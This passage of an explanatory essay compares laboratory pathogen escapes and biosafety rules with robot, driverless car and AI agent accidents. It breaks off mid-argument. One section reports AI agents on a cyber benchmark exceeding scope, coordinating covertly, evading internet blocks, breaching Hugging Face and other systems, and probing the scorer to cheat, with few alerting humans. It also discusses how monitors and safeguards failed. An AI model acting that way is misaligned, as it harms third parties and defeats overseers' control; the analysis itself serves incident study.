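Epidemiologists measure how readily a disease spreads with the basic reproduction number, R₀. *Cellular Superspreaders* defines it as the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody else is immune. As with a reactor's multiplication factor, the threshold is 1, and an outbreak ends if R₀ is below it. With an R₀ of 3, one case leads on average to 3, then 9, then 27, and about 59,000 in the tenth generation if nobody intervenes.

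With an average of 3, some people can infect many others while some infect nobody. Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, analysed contact-tracing data from eight diseases and found that a few people often cause most of the infections. This makes outbreaks rarer, but those that do occur grow faster. Only the average matters in a working reactor because it contains so many neutrons, but an escape usually starts with one person, who may infect nobody.

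SARS, a severe lung disease that appeared in China in late 2002, spread very unevenly. Epidemiologists describe the unevenness with a dispersion parameter, *d*, which is lower when fewer people cause most of the spread. *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology* gives 0.16 for SARS in Singapore. If *q* is the probability that the chain of infections from a single case dies out by itself, then

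q = (1 + R₀ × (1 − q) / d)^(−d)

The unknown *q* appears on both sides because a chain of infection ends only if the chains started by each newly infected person also end. With an R₀ of 3 and a *d* of 0.16, *q* is about 0.76, which can be checked by substitution: (1 + 3 × 0.24 / 0.16)^(−0.16) = 5.5^(−0.16) ≈ 0.76. About three in four single-case escapes would therefore die out without any intervention. Most of these would end with the first case, because in this model 62% of infected people infect nobody. If everyone were equally infectious, with the same R₀, only about 6% of escapes would die out.

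This protection weakens as the number of escapes grows. The probability that ten separate escapes all die out is 0.76¹⁰, or about 6%, so there is about a 94% chance that at least one takes hold. Three escapes would still all die out 44% of the time, so a few escapes without an outbreak may only be luck.

The chance that an escape dies out depends on the disease. *Scenario analysis for potential community spread of Andes virus (ANDV)* simulated outbreaks of a South American virus that spreads unevenly, and more than 60% died out within 120 days even at an R₀ of 3.35. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* simulated influenza escapes in populated areas and found that about 25% started an outbreak at an R₀ of 1.1, and more than 80% at an R₀ above 2. It is therefore reasonable to expect most SARS escapes to die out, but not most escapes of a highly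 contagious flu.

### What has escaped

Health authorities ended the SARS epidemic in July 2003 by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. The virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore and Taiwan later that year and in Beijing in 2004. In Singapore, a student working on a different virus caught SARS from a contaminated sample. In Taiwan, a researcher caught it while cleaning up a spill. Neither infected anyone else. In Beijing, two researchers at the national virology institute fell ill. One infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected others. Isolation and quarantine stopped the outbreak after nine cases.

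People can recall some pathogens, in the sense of containing them after they escape. Isolating the sick helped contain SARS because patients are most infectious when they are already obviously ill, so isolation prevents most of the spread. It works less well against influenza, which people can pass on before they feel unwell.

Containing an escaped organism also depends on how quickly the outbreak is recognised. In 1966 a mild strain of smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England. Britain had already eliminated the disease, and doctors did not recognise it until around the 45th case. *Introducing the Outbreak Threshold in Epidemiology* estimates that further spread was nearly certain after about nine cases. When smallpox escaped in Birmingham again in 1978, the authorities quickly isolated the first patient and the one person she had infected. The first patient died, and nobody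 is known to have died of smallpox since.

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out on farms near Pirbright in Surrey. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated in animals, but a research institute and a vaccine manufacturer that shared a site nearby both used it. Investigators concluded that live virus had probably leaked from old drainage pipes the two shared, and that lorries from building work had carried contaminated mud onto the road. People at the site knew the pipes were in poor condition but had not agreed on who should pay to replace them. The infection reached eight farms before vets ended the outbreak by slaughtering herds and restricting the movement of livestock.

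The 1977 influenza spread much further, and its origin is still in dispute. H1N1, a type of flu, had vanished from people in 1957. It reappeared in north-east China in May 1977, then in the Soviet Union, and soon spread worldwide. Flu viruses normally accumulate mutations every year, but *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* reports that this one was almost identical to samples from 1950. The virus had almost certainly been stored in a freezer in the years between.

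How the virus got out is less clear. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats it as an accidental laboratory release, while the study of frozen sequences allows for either a laboratory accident or an escape from a trial of a live vaccine. Many of the 1977 samples grew poorly at higher temperatures, a trait associated with weakened vaccine strains. Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall argued in 2015 that vaccine work gone wrong was more plausible than an ordinary laboratory accident. The difference matters because better laboratory containment would not prevent an escape from a trial in which doctors deliberately gave people a live virus. Nobody recalled the virus in either case, and its descendants circulated until a new H1N1 strain displaced them in 2009.

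Secrecy makes some cases impossible to judge. In the autumn of 2026 Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old researcher at a plague institute in Irkutsk, Siberia, died of a lung infection. The first reports blamed pneumonic plague. The virologist Rasmussen (2026) writes in *The Plague That Never Wasn't* that Russia told the World Health Organization that the cause of her pneumonia was unknown, that no laboratory accident had happened and that there were no further cases. The Irish Times' *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (2026) links the distrust of such statements to the Soviet biological weapons programme. The distrust has a basis, because the Soviet government blamed bad meat after anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people in 1979. That history is a reason to want independent tests in Irkutsk, but it is not evidence of an escape. Officials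 had still not said what killed Shipilova when Young (2026) reviewed the case in *Russia's plague lab mystery* in late October.

*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, which caused relatively few deaths. The true number of exposures is probably higher, because a worker who recovers from an ordinary-looking fever may never learn what caused it.

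### How likely is a laboratory pandemic?

The odds of an escape became a political question after two laboratories, one of them Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam, produced versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread more easily between mammals. H5N1 had killed more than 60% of the people known to have caught it. The researchers wanted to find out which genetic changes public health officials should watch for in nature. According to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*, flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work in early 2012, but the pause lasted more than eight months.

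*Gain-of-Function Research* reports that in 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two American public health researchers, estimated that a laboratory at the second-highest of four safety levels has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. They estimated that such a pandemic would kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people.

American records suggested about one laboratory infection per 500 laboratory-years, or 0.2%. In simulations, one infected worker had a 5% to 60% chance of starting uncontrolled spread. Multiplying these gives a 0.01% to 0.12% chance of uncontrolled spread per laboratory-year. At the high end, a roughly 0.1% chance of 1.4 billion deaths gives an expected toll of 1.4 million per laboratory-year. At the low end, a 0.01% chance of 2 million deaths gives 200, though the published range starts at 2,000.

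Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that past infections with other pathogens are a fair guide to accidents with modified flu, and that an escaped virus would spread as it does in the simulations. Their highest estimate of deaths also assumes that the virus would stay about as lethal as H5N1 had been among known patients. That is the most doubtful assumption, because doctors tend to miss mild cases and a virus may become less deadly as it adapts to a new host.

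Fouchier started from the same data and argued that, given his laboratory's special precautions, the laboratory would cause a pandemic once in 33 billion years. He had good reason to think it safer than average. But his figure is at least three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, and the risk can be that small only if the precautions hardly ever fail together. A single labelling error can make them all fail at once, because staff who do not know what is in a tube will not take special precautions with it. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* describes how test kits sent to laboratories in 18 countries in 2005 accidentally contained H2N2, a flu virus that had not circulated in people since 1968.

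Other estimates are closer to Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated that accidents across all American research of this type have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* multiplies this by two to include deliberate misuse and by another four to include the rest of the world, both rough guesses, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

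Small yearly risks also add up. Fourteen laboratories were working on mammal-transmissible bird flu as of 2017. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, they would together have a 1.4% to 13% chance of starting a pandemic over ten years. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, similarly concluded that even a moderate research programme would pose substantial risks to human life. They argued that it could be justified only if its benefits were large enough and no safer research could provide them.

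### Biosafety levels and Asilomar

Laboratories use four biosafety levels to match their precautions to the hazard:

| Level | Typical organisms | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill | Handwashing, ordinary benches |
| 2 | Causes of moderate disease, such as salmonella | Restricted access, ventilated cabinets for work that makes splashes or droplets |
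| 3 | Causes of serious disease that can spread through the air, such as tuberculosis | Two sets of doors, air that flows inwards, all open work in cabinets |
| 4 | Often fatal pathogens that are hard to treat, such as Ebola virus | Suits with their own air supply or sealed cabinets, decontamination on leaving, an isolated zone |

The cabinet, the room and the building are successive barriers, like those in a nuclear plant, but a worker who is infected without knowing it can walk out through all of them. Regular staff testing would help because it can detect an infection even when the barriers have failed and nobody has noticed an accident.

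Biologists can also build containment into an organism, for example by using a strain that needs a nutrient found only in the laboratory. This safeguard still works after the organism escapes, but it is rarely perfect. Under American guidelines for one class of such strains, no more than one cell in 100 million should survive outside. A litre of dense bacterial culture can contain a trillion cells, so about 10,000 could still survive.

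Both kinds of containment were central to the February 1975 conference at Asilomar, California. Researchers had learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species, and some worried that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire a cancer gene and spread. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend certain experiments. At Asilomar, about 140 people, most of them scientists, agreed to replace the pause with rules. Riskier experiments would need stronger physical containment and weakened host organisms. They also agreed that nobody should yet do the most dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or genes for potent toxins.

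The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines in 1976, then began relaxing them in 1978 as evidence grew that ordinary recombinant DNA work was much safer than people had feared. By the early 1980s, most experiments were exempt or needed only low-level containment. Starting strict and loosening later was sensible, and it was possible because the first experiments went well. If the original fear had been right, one early mistake could have had permanent effects.

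The organisers deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda, even though the Soviet Union was then setting up a secret programme to make them with the new techniques. Critics also objected that scientists had written the rules for their own work. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT until a panel of local residents had reviewed it. The residents allowed the work to continue with extra safeguards, which suggests that involving the public need not have led to a ban.

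NIH now wants to replace the 1976 framework. The present guidelines apply to genetically modified material, but several of the best-known escapes involved natural viruses. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes rules for all biohazards, and the comment period closed on 19 October. Laboratories would have to report any incident at biosafety level 3 or 4, including possible exposures, according to a table of changes from NIH (2026).

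### Mirror life and the American rules

Asilomar allowed most of the work to proceed under containment. In December 2024 an international group of scientists argued in *Science* that nobody should create mirror life.

Many biological molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, predators and most antibiotics depend on molecules that fit together by shape, so they might fail against it. *Mirror Life*, from the American research institute RAND, argues that preventing the creation of such an organism is the only reliable defence, because a viable one might be impossible to contain.

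Nobody has made a mirror organism. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* cites expert estimates that one could be made within the next few decades. It is also uncertain whether a mirror bacterium would thrive, since much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for it. Releasing one to find out would be unsafe, so the decision has to rest on theory and partial tests.

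Mint's opinion article *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* reports that the moratorium has held so far and contrasts it with the lack of restraint in AI. Kate Adamala, the lead author of the 2024 paper, had helped lead a government-funded project on mirror cells and gave up that work. According to the article, the moratorium has held because the researchers were few and agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, no company had invested in the dangerous capability, and no state had staked its competitive position on it. AI meets hardly any of these conditions. However, the two years of restraint are less impressive because nobody can make a mirror cell yet.

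Scientists remain divided over a ban. RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories* notes that individual mirror molecules could be useful in medicine, and that there is no established way to decide which steps towards a mirror organism to restrict. As of September 2026, no government had banned the research by law, according to the Chinese news report *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (Huxiu, 2026).

However, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. These include increasing transmissibility and recreating an extinct pathogen, and a footnote adds mirror organisms. An independent body must review borderline projects. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding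 and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit ban on such research. The virologist Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomed it, particularly because it does not depend on a fixed list of pathogens. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of banning research that could help fight disease.

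Lipsitch has long wanted stricter rules, but in comments for the Chinese report he said this policy could prove too loose or too strict. His worry seems justified. The policy prohibits dangerous research outright, but in another footnote officials are asked to weigh the medical benefits of such research against the harm. Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 remain on hold, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends objective criteria, which would at least let researchers know in advance how their work will be judged.

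Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue detailed guidance, and universities have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. The policy does not prohibit privately funded research. Jones Day (2026), an American law firm, noted in mid-November that the government acknowledges that stopping all such work would require new legislation.

### What AI has borrowed from biosafety

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on the biosafety levels. Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities that did not yet give much practical help. Level 3 covered models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that had some ability to act autonomously. Each higher level required stronger protection against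 theft and misuse. Anthropic first applied Level 3 protections in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons.

AI development differs from laboratory work with pathogens in two large ways. Microbiologists usually know roughly how dangerous an organism is before they choose a laboratory for it, whereas an AI company has to train a model before it can test what the model can do. AI companies also sell access to their models to millions of people, while laboratories keep their pathogens inside, so AI companies' safeguards have to prevent harmful use as well as escape.

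In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if a model's abilities got ahead of its safeguards, much as biosafety rules bar a laboratory without the right containment rooms from working on Ebola. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped this promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies on published plans for safeguards, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and on Risk Reports.

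The argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, a careless one may take the lead. That may be true, but the change makes the required level of safety depend on what rivals are doing. A university could not justify handling Ebola on an open bench by pointing out that another university was about to do the same. Biosafety levels work partly because funders and regulators can enforce them on every laboratory at once, and Anthropic could never enforce safety rules on its competitors.

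### Can anyone recall a released model?

In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating. A company can change or withdraw a model within hours if it runs only on the company's own computers, but not once other people have the weights on their machines.

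Publishing weights is therefore irreversible, like the escape of an organism, but weights spread differently. A file has no reproduction number of its own, because a person or a program has to copy it, and it does nothing until someone runs it. The weights of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in January 2025, are 671 billion numbers. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, so holding them in memory requires at least nine chips with 80 gigabytes each. Most households can't afford that, but a company or a well-funded criminal group can, and smaller models run on a laptop. Governments can make large models harder to use by controlling chips or data centres, whereas a virus needs only a host. This difference would shrink if a model could obtain computers and copy itself without help.

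In one respect, model weights are harder to get rid of than organisms, because a file on a disk can survive without spreading. A chain of infections can end by chance, as most SARS escapes would. The 1977 influenza virus is the closest biological equivalent to stored weights because it lasted for decades in storage after it had disappeared from the population. Old weights become less dangerous as people repair the software flaws that a model could exploit, much as an old virus does when a population builds up immunity.

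Publishing a model's weights also lets outside researchers examine the model and keeps users from depending on one company. A developer who wants these benefits has to finish the safety tests before publication, and the tests have to allow for what other people might later train the model to do.

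## How have robots and AI agents gone out of control so far?

Industrial robots have killed people since 1979 and driverless cars since 2018, whereas the best-documented break-ins by AI agents acting on their own all happened in 2026. The robots and cars mostly did harm by following their programming in situations nobody had prepared them for. Some of the agents did things their instructions prohibited.

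### Factory robots

A typical industrial robot is a mechanical arm that repeats a programmed movement, such as welding a car door. Murashov and colleagues point out that most industrial robots do not sense their surroundings, so the arm keeps moving along its path even if a person is in the way.

*Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) counted 41 deaths over those 26 years. According to Safety+Health's *Study of robot-related worker deaths highlights safety challenges*, a robot struck the worker in 78% of cases, often during maintenance, and 83% of cases involved stationary robots. Many of the victims had therefore come within a robot's reach as part of their job.

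The count is uncertain. EHS Today reports that researchers at NIOSH, the US institute for research on workplace safety, where Layne also works, had earlier found at least 61 deaths for 1992 to 2015, which is more than Layne found over a longer period. The two counts probably used different criteria for which deaths were robot-related. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety* notes that injury records have no standard code for robots. Even the first death is easy to miss. CDC (1985), a case report from the US public health agency, described a death as the first documented robot-related death in the country, although a robot had killed a worker at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979.

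Sanders and colleagues (2024) found 77 robot accidents, which caused 93 injuries, in the severe injury reports that American employers filed between 2015 and 2022. Stationary robots mostly crushed or severed fingers and broke bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots, which carry goods around warehouses, caused 23 of the accidents and mostly broke legs.

The usual safeguard is a fence with an interlocked gate, which cuts the robot's power when somebody opens it. Maintenance staff are also supposed to lock the power off so that a colleague cannot restart the robot while they are inside. Programmers sometimes have to stand near a live robot to teach it a movement. The robot then moves no faster than 25 centimetres a second, and the programmer holds a switch that stops it if they let go or clench their hand, because a frightened person may do either.

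These measures work less well against people who have a reason to enter a robot's work area. In the 1985 case, a robot pinned a die-casting operator against a fixed pole inside that area. The investigators thought the barrier had probably been less effective against deliberate entry than accidental entry, and that neither the operator nor his colleagues had recognised the danger of the pole.

The main international standard, ISO 10218, was last revised in 2025 and also covers robots that work beside people without a fence. Such a robot must slow down or stop when somebody comes close, or move gently enough not to injure them in a collision. The company that installs it must assess the whole workstation, including whatever the robot is holding, because even a gently moving arm can injure someone if it holds a knife.

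### Driverless cars

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her movement. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

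Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo built into the car, and had programmed its own software to wait a second before braking hard, to avoid false alarms. This left the safety driver as the last safeguard, and she had been looking at her phone. The investigators blamed both her inattention and Uber's poor safety culture, because people are known to be bad at watching an automatic system that rarely needs them to step in.

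In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries. Pulling over is usually sensible after a crash, but here this safety measure caused part of the harm, much as the relief valve did at Three Mile Island.

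California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because the company had not told regulators clearly about the dragging. Cruise then recalled all 950 of its cars to change their software. It could do this because it controlled every car, unlike a developer whose model weights are on other people's computers. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Two accidents cannot show whether driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers. In a peer-reviewed paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles with that of human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Waymo had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death, and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. In an earlier paper covering 7.1 million miles, the team reported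 0.6 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 2.8 for human drivers.

Waymo employees wrote the paper, although the crash reports come from a public federal database. The results apply to one company's cars in four cities. Serious injuries were so rare that the true reduction in them could be anywhere from 39% to 99%.

The mileage is too low to compare deaths. The United States has about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over the same distance. Even if the driverless cars caused none, the 95% upper limit from the 3/*n* rule would be 3/56.7 million, or 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about four times the human average. A company would need about 240 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better than that average. The evidence on injuries is strong, though, and driverless cars are one kind of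 autonomous machine whose safety researchers can compare with that of humans.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack software. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof.

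METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had three investigators at OpenAI's offices for six days. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and many with enough budget to run for days.

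Some of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They used an internal software store as a message board and reached the internet, although OpenAI had meant to block access to it. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

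The agents did not need the attack, even to cheat. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the inquiry that within four hours the agents had a universal way to produce the hidden text. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the text. Most of the agents that joined the attack did so to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers at once and received full marks.

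**Safeguards.** OpenAI had deliberately switched off several safeguards to measure the most that its models could do. According to its technical report, the agents ran without the cyber safeguards, standing instructions and automatic review of actions that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also didn't run its monitor of the models' written reasoning on this test. Later, when it knew what to look for, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer, and that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

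**Harm.** The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets, but the company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials. The agents had also taken over a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company. By 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

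**Detection.** Hugging Face noticed first. Hugging Face's later timeline covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, with the agents inside its systems for about two and a half days. It disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, eight days after the agents got in, and made the connection the next day. It had missed several earlier chances:

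| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet during training | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert that responders traced to agents in an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | The software store had failed, and agents had gained administrator control of it | Rebuilt the store, added restrictions and restarted tests on 7 July |
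| 19 July | Unusual use of credentials | Began stopping the tests and investigating |

**Regaining control.** A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR suspects that an unknown outside process ended their runs. If so, the attack may have lost much of its force by luck, a week before OpenAI knew about it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. After its own alert, OpenAI stopped the tests and deactivated and encrypted the internal model. OpenAI could have ended the agents' runs throughout the incident, but for most of that time it did not know that it needed to.

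### Other incidents and the pauses

Other companies besides OpenAI have been affected. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The earliest test dated back to April and became public only after three or four months. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in early September. William Brangham and Courtney Norris of the American broadcaster PBS mention a similar event at Meta.

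The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. That is about 8%, and if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 15%. The result is useful because the institute also reported the runs in which nothing went wrong. However, it is weak evidence about ordinary use, because cyber tests ask agents to attack things. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, reports that in the institute's July evaluations every frontier model either cheated or tried to.

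OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August on the latest models it intended to release, and did not start its largest planned training run until 28 August. It also told staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Anthropic stopped external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

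OpenAI announced a second, broader pause in September, covering all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during training on 20 September. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

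These pauses show that the companies could still stop their systems. The September incident also suggests that the August measures had not been enough.

### Accident, carelessness or disobedience?

Commentators have interpreted the Hugging Face breach in three ways. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's theory of accidents in complex systems. It compares the breach with the internet worm that Bryson and Kime described, which a graduate student, Robert Morris, released in 1988. The worm reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet, and led the United States to set up its first computer emergency response team. On this view, a fairly minor accident is useful because it exposes weaknesses before a deliberate attacker finds them.

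Perrow's theory fits the way the breach developed. Impossible tasks, a shared software store and thousands of agents running at once were each manageable, but few people would have predicted their combined effect. The research model had also been in training while an earlier message board existed, which may have taught it to look for another. But the theory is about failures that nobody understands in time, and OpenAI's staff had seen the message board in May and again in June. In this respect, the breach resembles Chernobyl and Fukushima more than Three Mile Island. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reaches a similar judgment about OpenAI's failure to respond.

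The second reading is that the company was to blame. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Klonick (2026) argued that OpenAI's models got out because the company had disabled its own safeguards and misconfigured its test, and that it then described the failure as proof of how powerful the models were. She thought this description worked as advertising shortly before the company sold shares to the public, and that it would push lawmakers towards the wrong remedies.

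Klonick wrote on 29 July, and reports published in August strengthened much of her case by revealing that a monitor was missing and that staff had not acted on warnings. Stephen Casper, a Harvard researcher, told Scientific American that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions should be standard, and that OpenAI seemed to have added it only afterwards. However, OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. An expert quoted in the same article called this kind of testing "totally normal", so the problem may not be limited to OpenAI.

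A badly built test environment explains how the agents could get out, but not why they tried. The security expert Bruce Schneier accepts that OpenAI turned a serious security failure into publicity. But he thinks, in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026), that the agents acted this way because AI models in general, like genies, can grant a request in ways the person asking did not expect or want.

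The third reading is that the breach is early evidence of AI systems acting against their instructions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls it an early example of AI that has "gone rogue", and OpenAI itself calls it a "warning shot". The strongest evidence is the agents' written reasoning. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw, and many wrote that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One continued anyway because "task impossible, peers doing it". Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. A few agents refused to take part, but METR found none that tried to alert a person and at most six that considered it.

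METR acknowledges a weakness in this evidence. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. The same model had taken part in the attack, and when reading the transcripts it made errors and often adopted the agents' point of view. The investigators checked what they could by hand.

Other facts fit the third reading less well if "rogue" means hostile to people or determined to escape. The agents' weights never left OpenAI's computers. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about deceiving people, and when Hugging Face cut off their access, some waited for it to come back. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI found that a training run that contributed to the research model had rewarded attempts to cheat, which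 became more common during the run. The agents may therefore have been repeating behaviour that had worked before.

The breach was a clear case of misalignment. It arguably counts as loss of control under the European wording, since OpenAI was not reliably directing its models, but not under the International AI Safety Report's, since ending the runs was neither impossible nor extremely costly. It was probably a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale, because the known damage was far below $1.4 billion.

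The third reading best explains why the attack began, since agents that stopped when they met an impossible task would have done no harm even in a badly designed environment. Klonick's reading best explains why the attack got so far, since a working monitor would probably have caught the agents that did not stop. The complex-system reading explains how ordinary weaknesses combined, but it excuses the missed warnings too easily.

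It is still unclear how general the behaviour is. METR's agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should also cover the causes in training and could take weeks or months.

### A record without a denominator

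Analysts can calculate reactor accidents per reactor-year, and Waymo's crashes per mile from the mileage it publishes. For factory robots, they can at least make a rough estimate. If American industry used an average of 150,000 robots a year, which is only an assumption, 41 deaths in 26 years would be about one per 95,000 robot-years.

Nobody has published a comparable figure for AI agents. It would need to show the total hours agents had worked, ideally broken down by what they were allowed to do, since an hour of summarising emails is much less risky than an hour of attacking software. Even for the ExploitGym test, METR could write only that there were "tens of thousands" of agents, because OpenAI had removed some of the numbers to protect its intellectual property. If there were at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers made up no more than 3.5% of them, but that percentage is hard to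 interpret because the agents were recruiting one another. An analyst could count the breach as 700 failures or as one, which would change the failure rate by a factor of 700. Reactor analysts have a milder version of this problem with Fukushima's three meltdowns, which they could count as one accident or three.

The number of incidents is uncertain too. A reactor operator will notice a melted core, but OpenAI did not notice that its agents had broken into another company. CNAS warns that laboratories may lack the monitoring to know how often such incidents happen. Suppose a company records five incidents in ten million agent-hours, or 0.5 per million, but detects only one in four. The true rate would be two per million. If better monitoring allowed the company to catch every incident, its recorded rate would quadruple even though its agents were no more dangerous than before.

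## Does loss of control make autonomous machines a different kind of danger?

AI agents have too short a record, and their incidents are too poorly counted, to rank them against reactors or viruses. People who call autonomous machines a different kind of danger therefore rely mostly on two arguments. One is Joy's argument about machines that copy themselves, and the other, which goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, is about machines that pursue goals. Either could be right without the other, because a computer worm copies itself without pursuing a goal, and a machine could resist its operators without copying itself.

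### Joy's argument from self-copying

Joy's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines can make copies of themselves, whereas a bomb goes off only once.
2. Something that copies itself can multiply faster than people can contain it.
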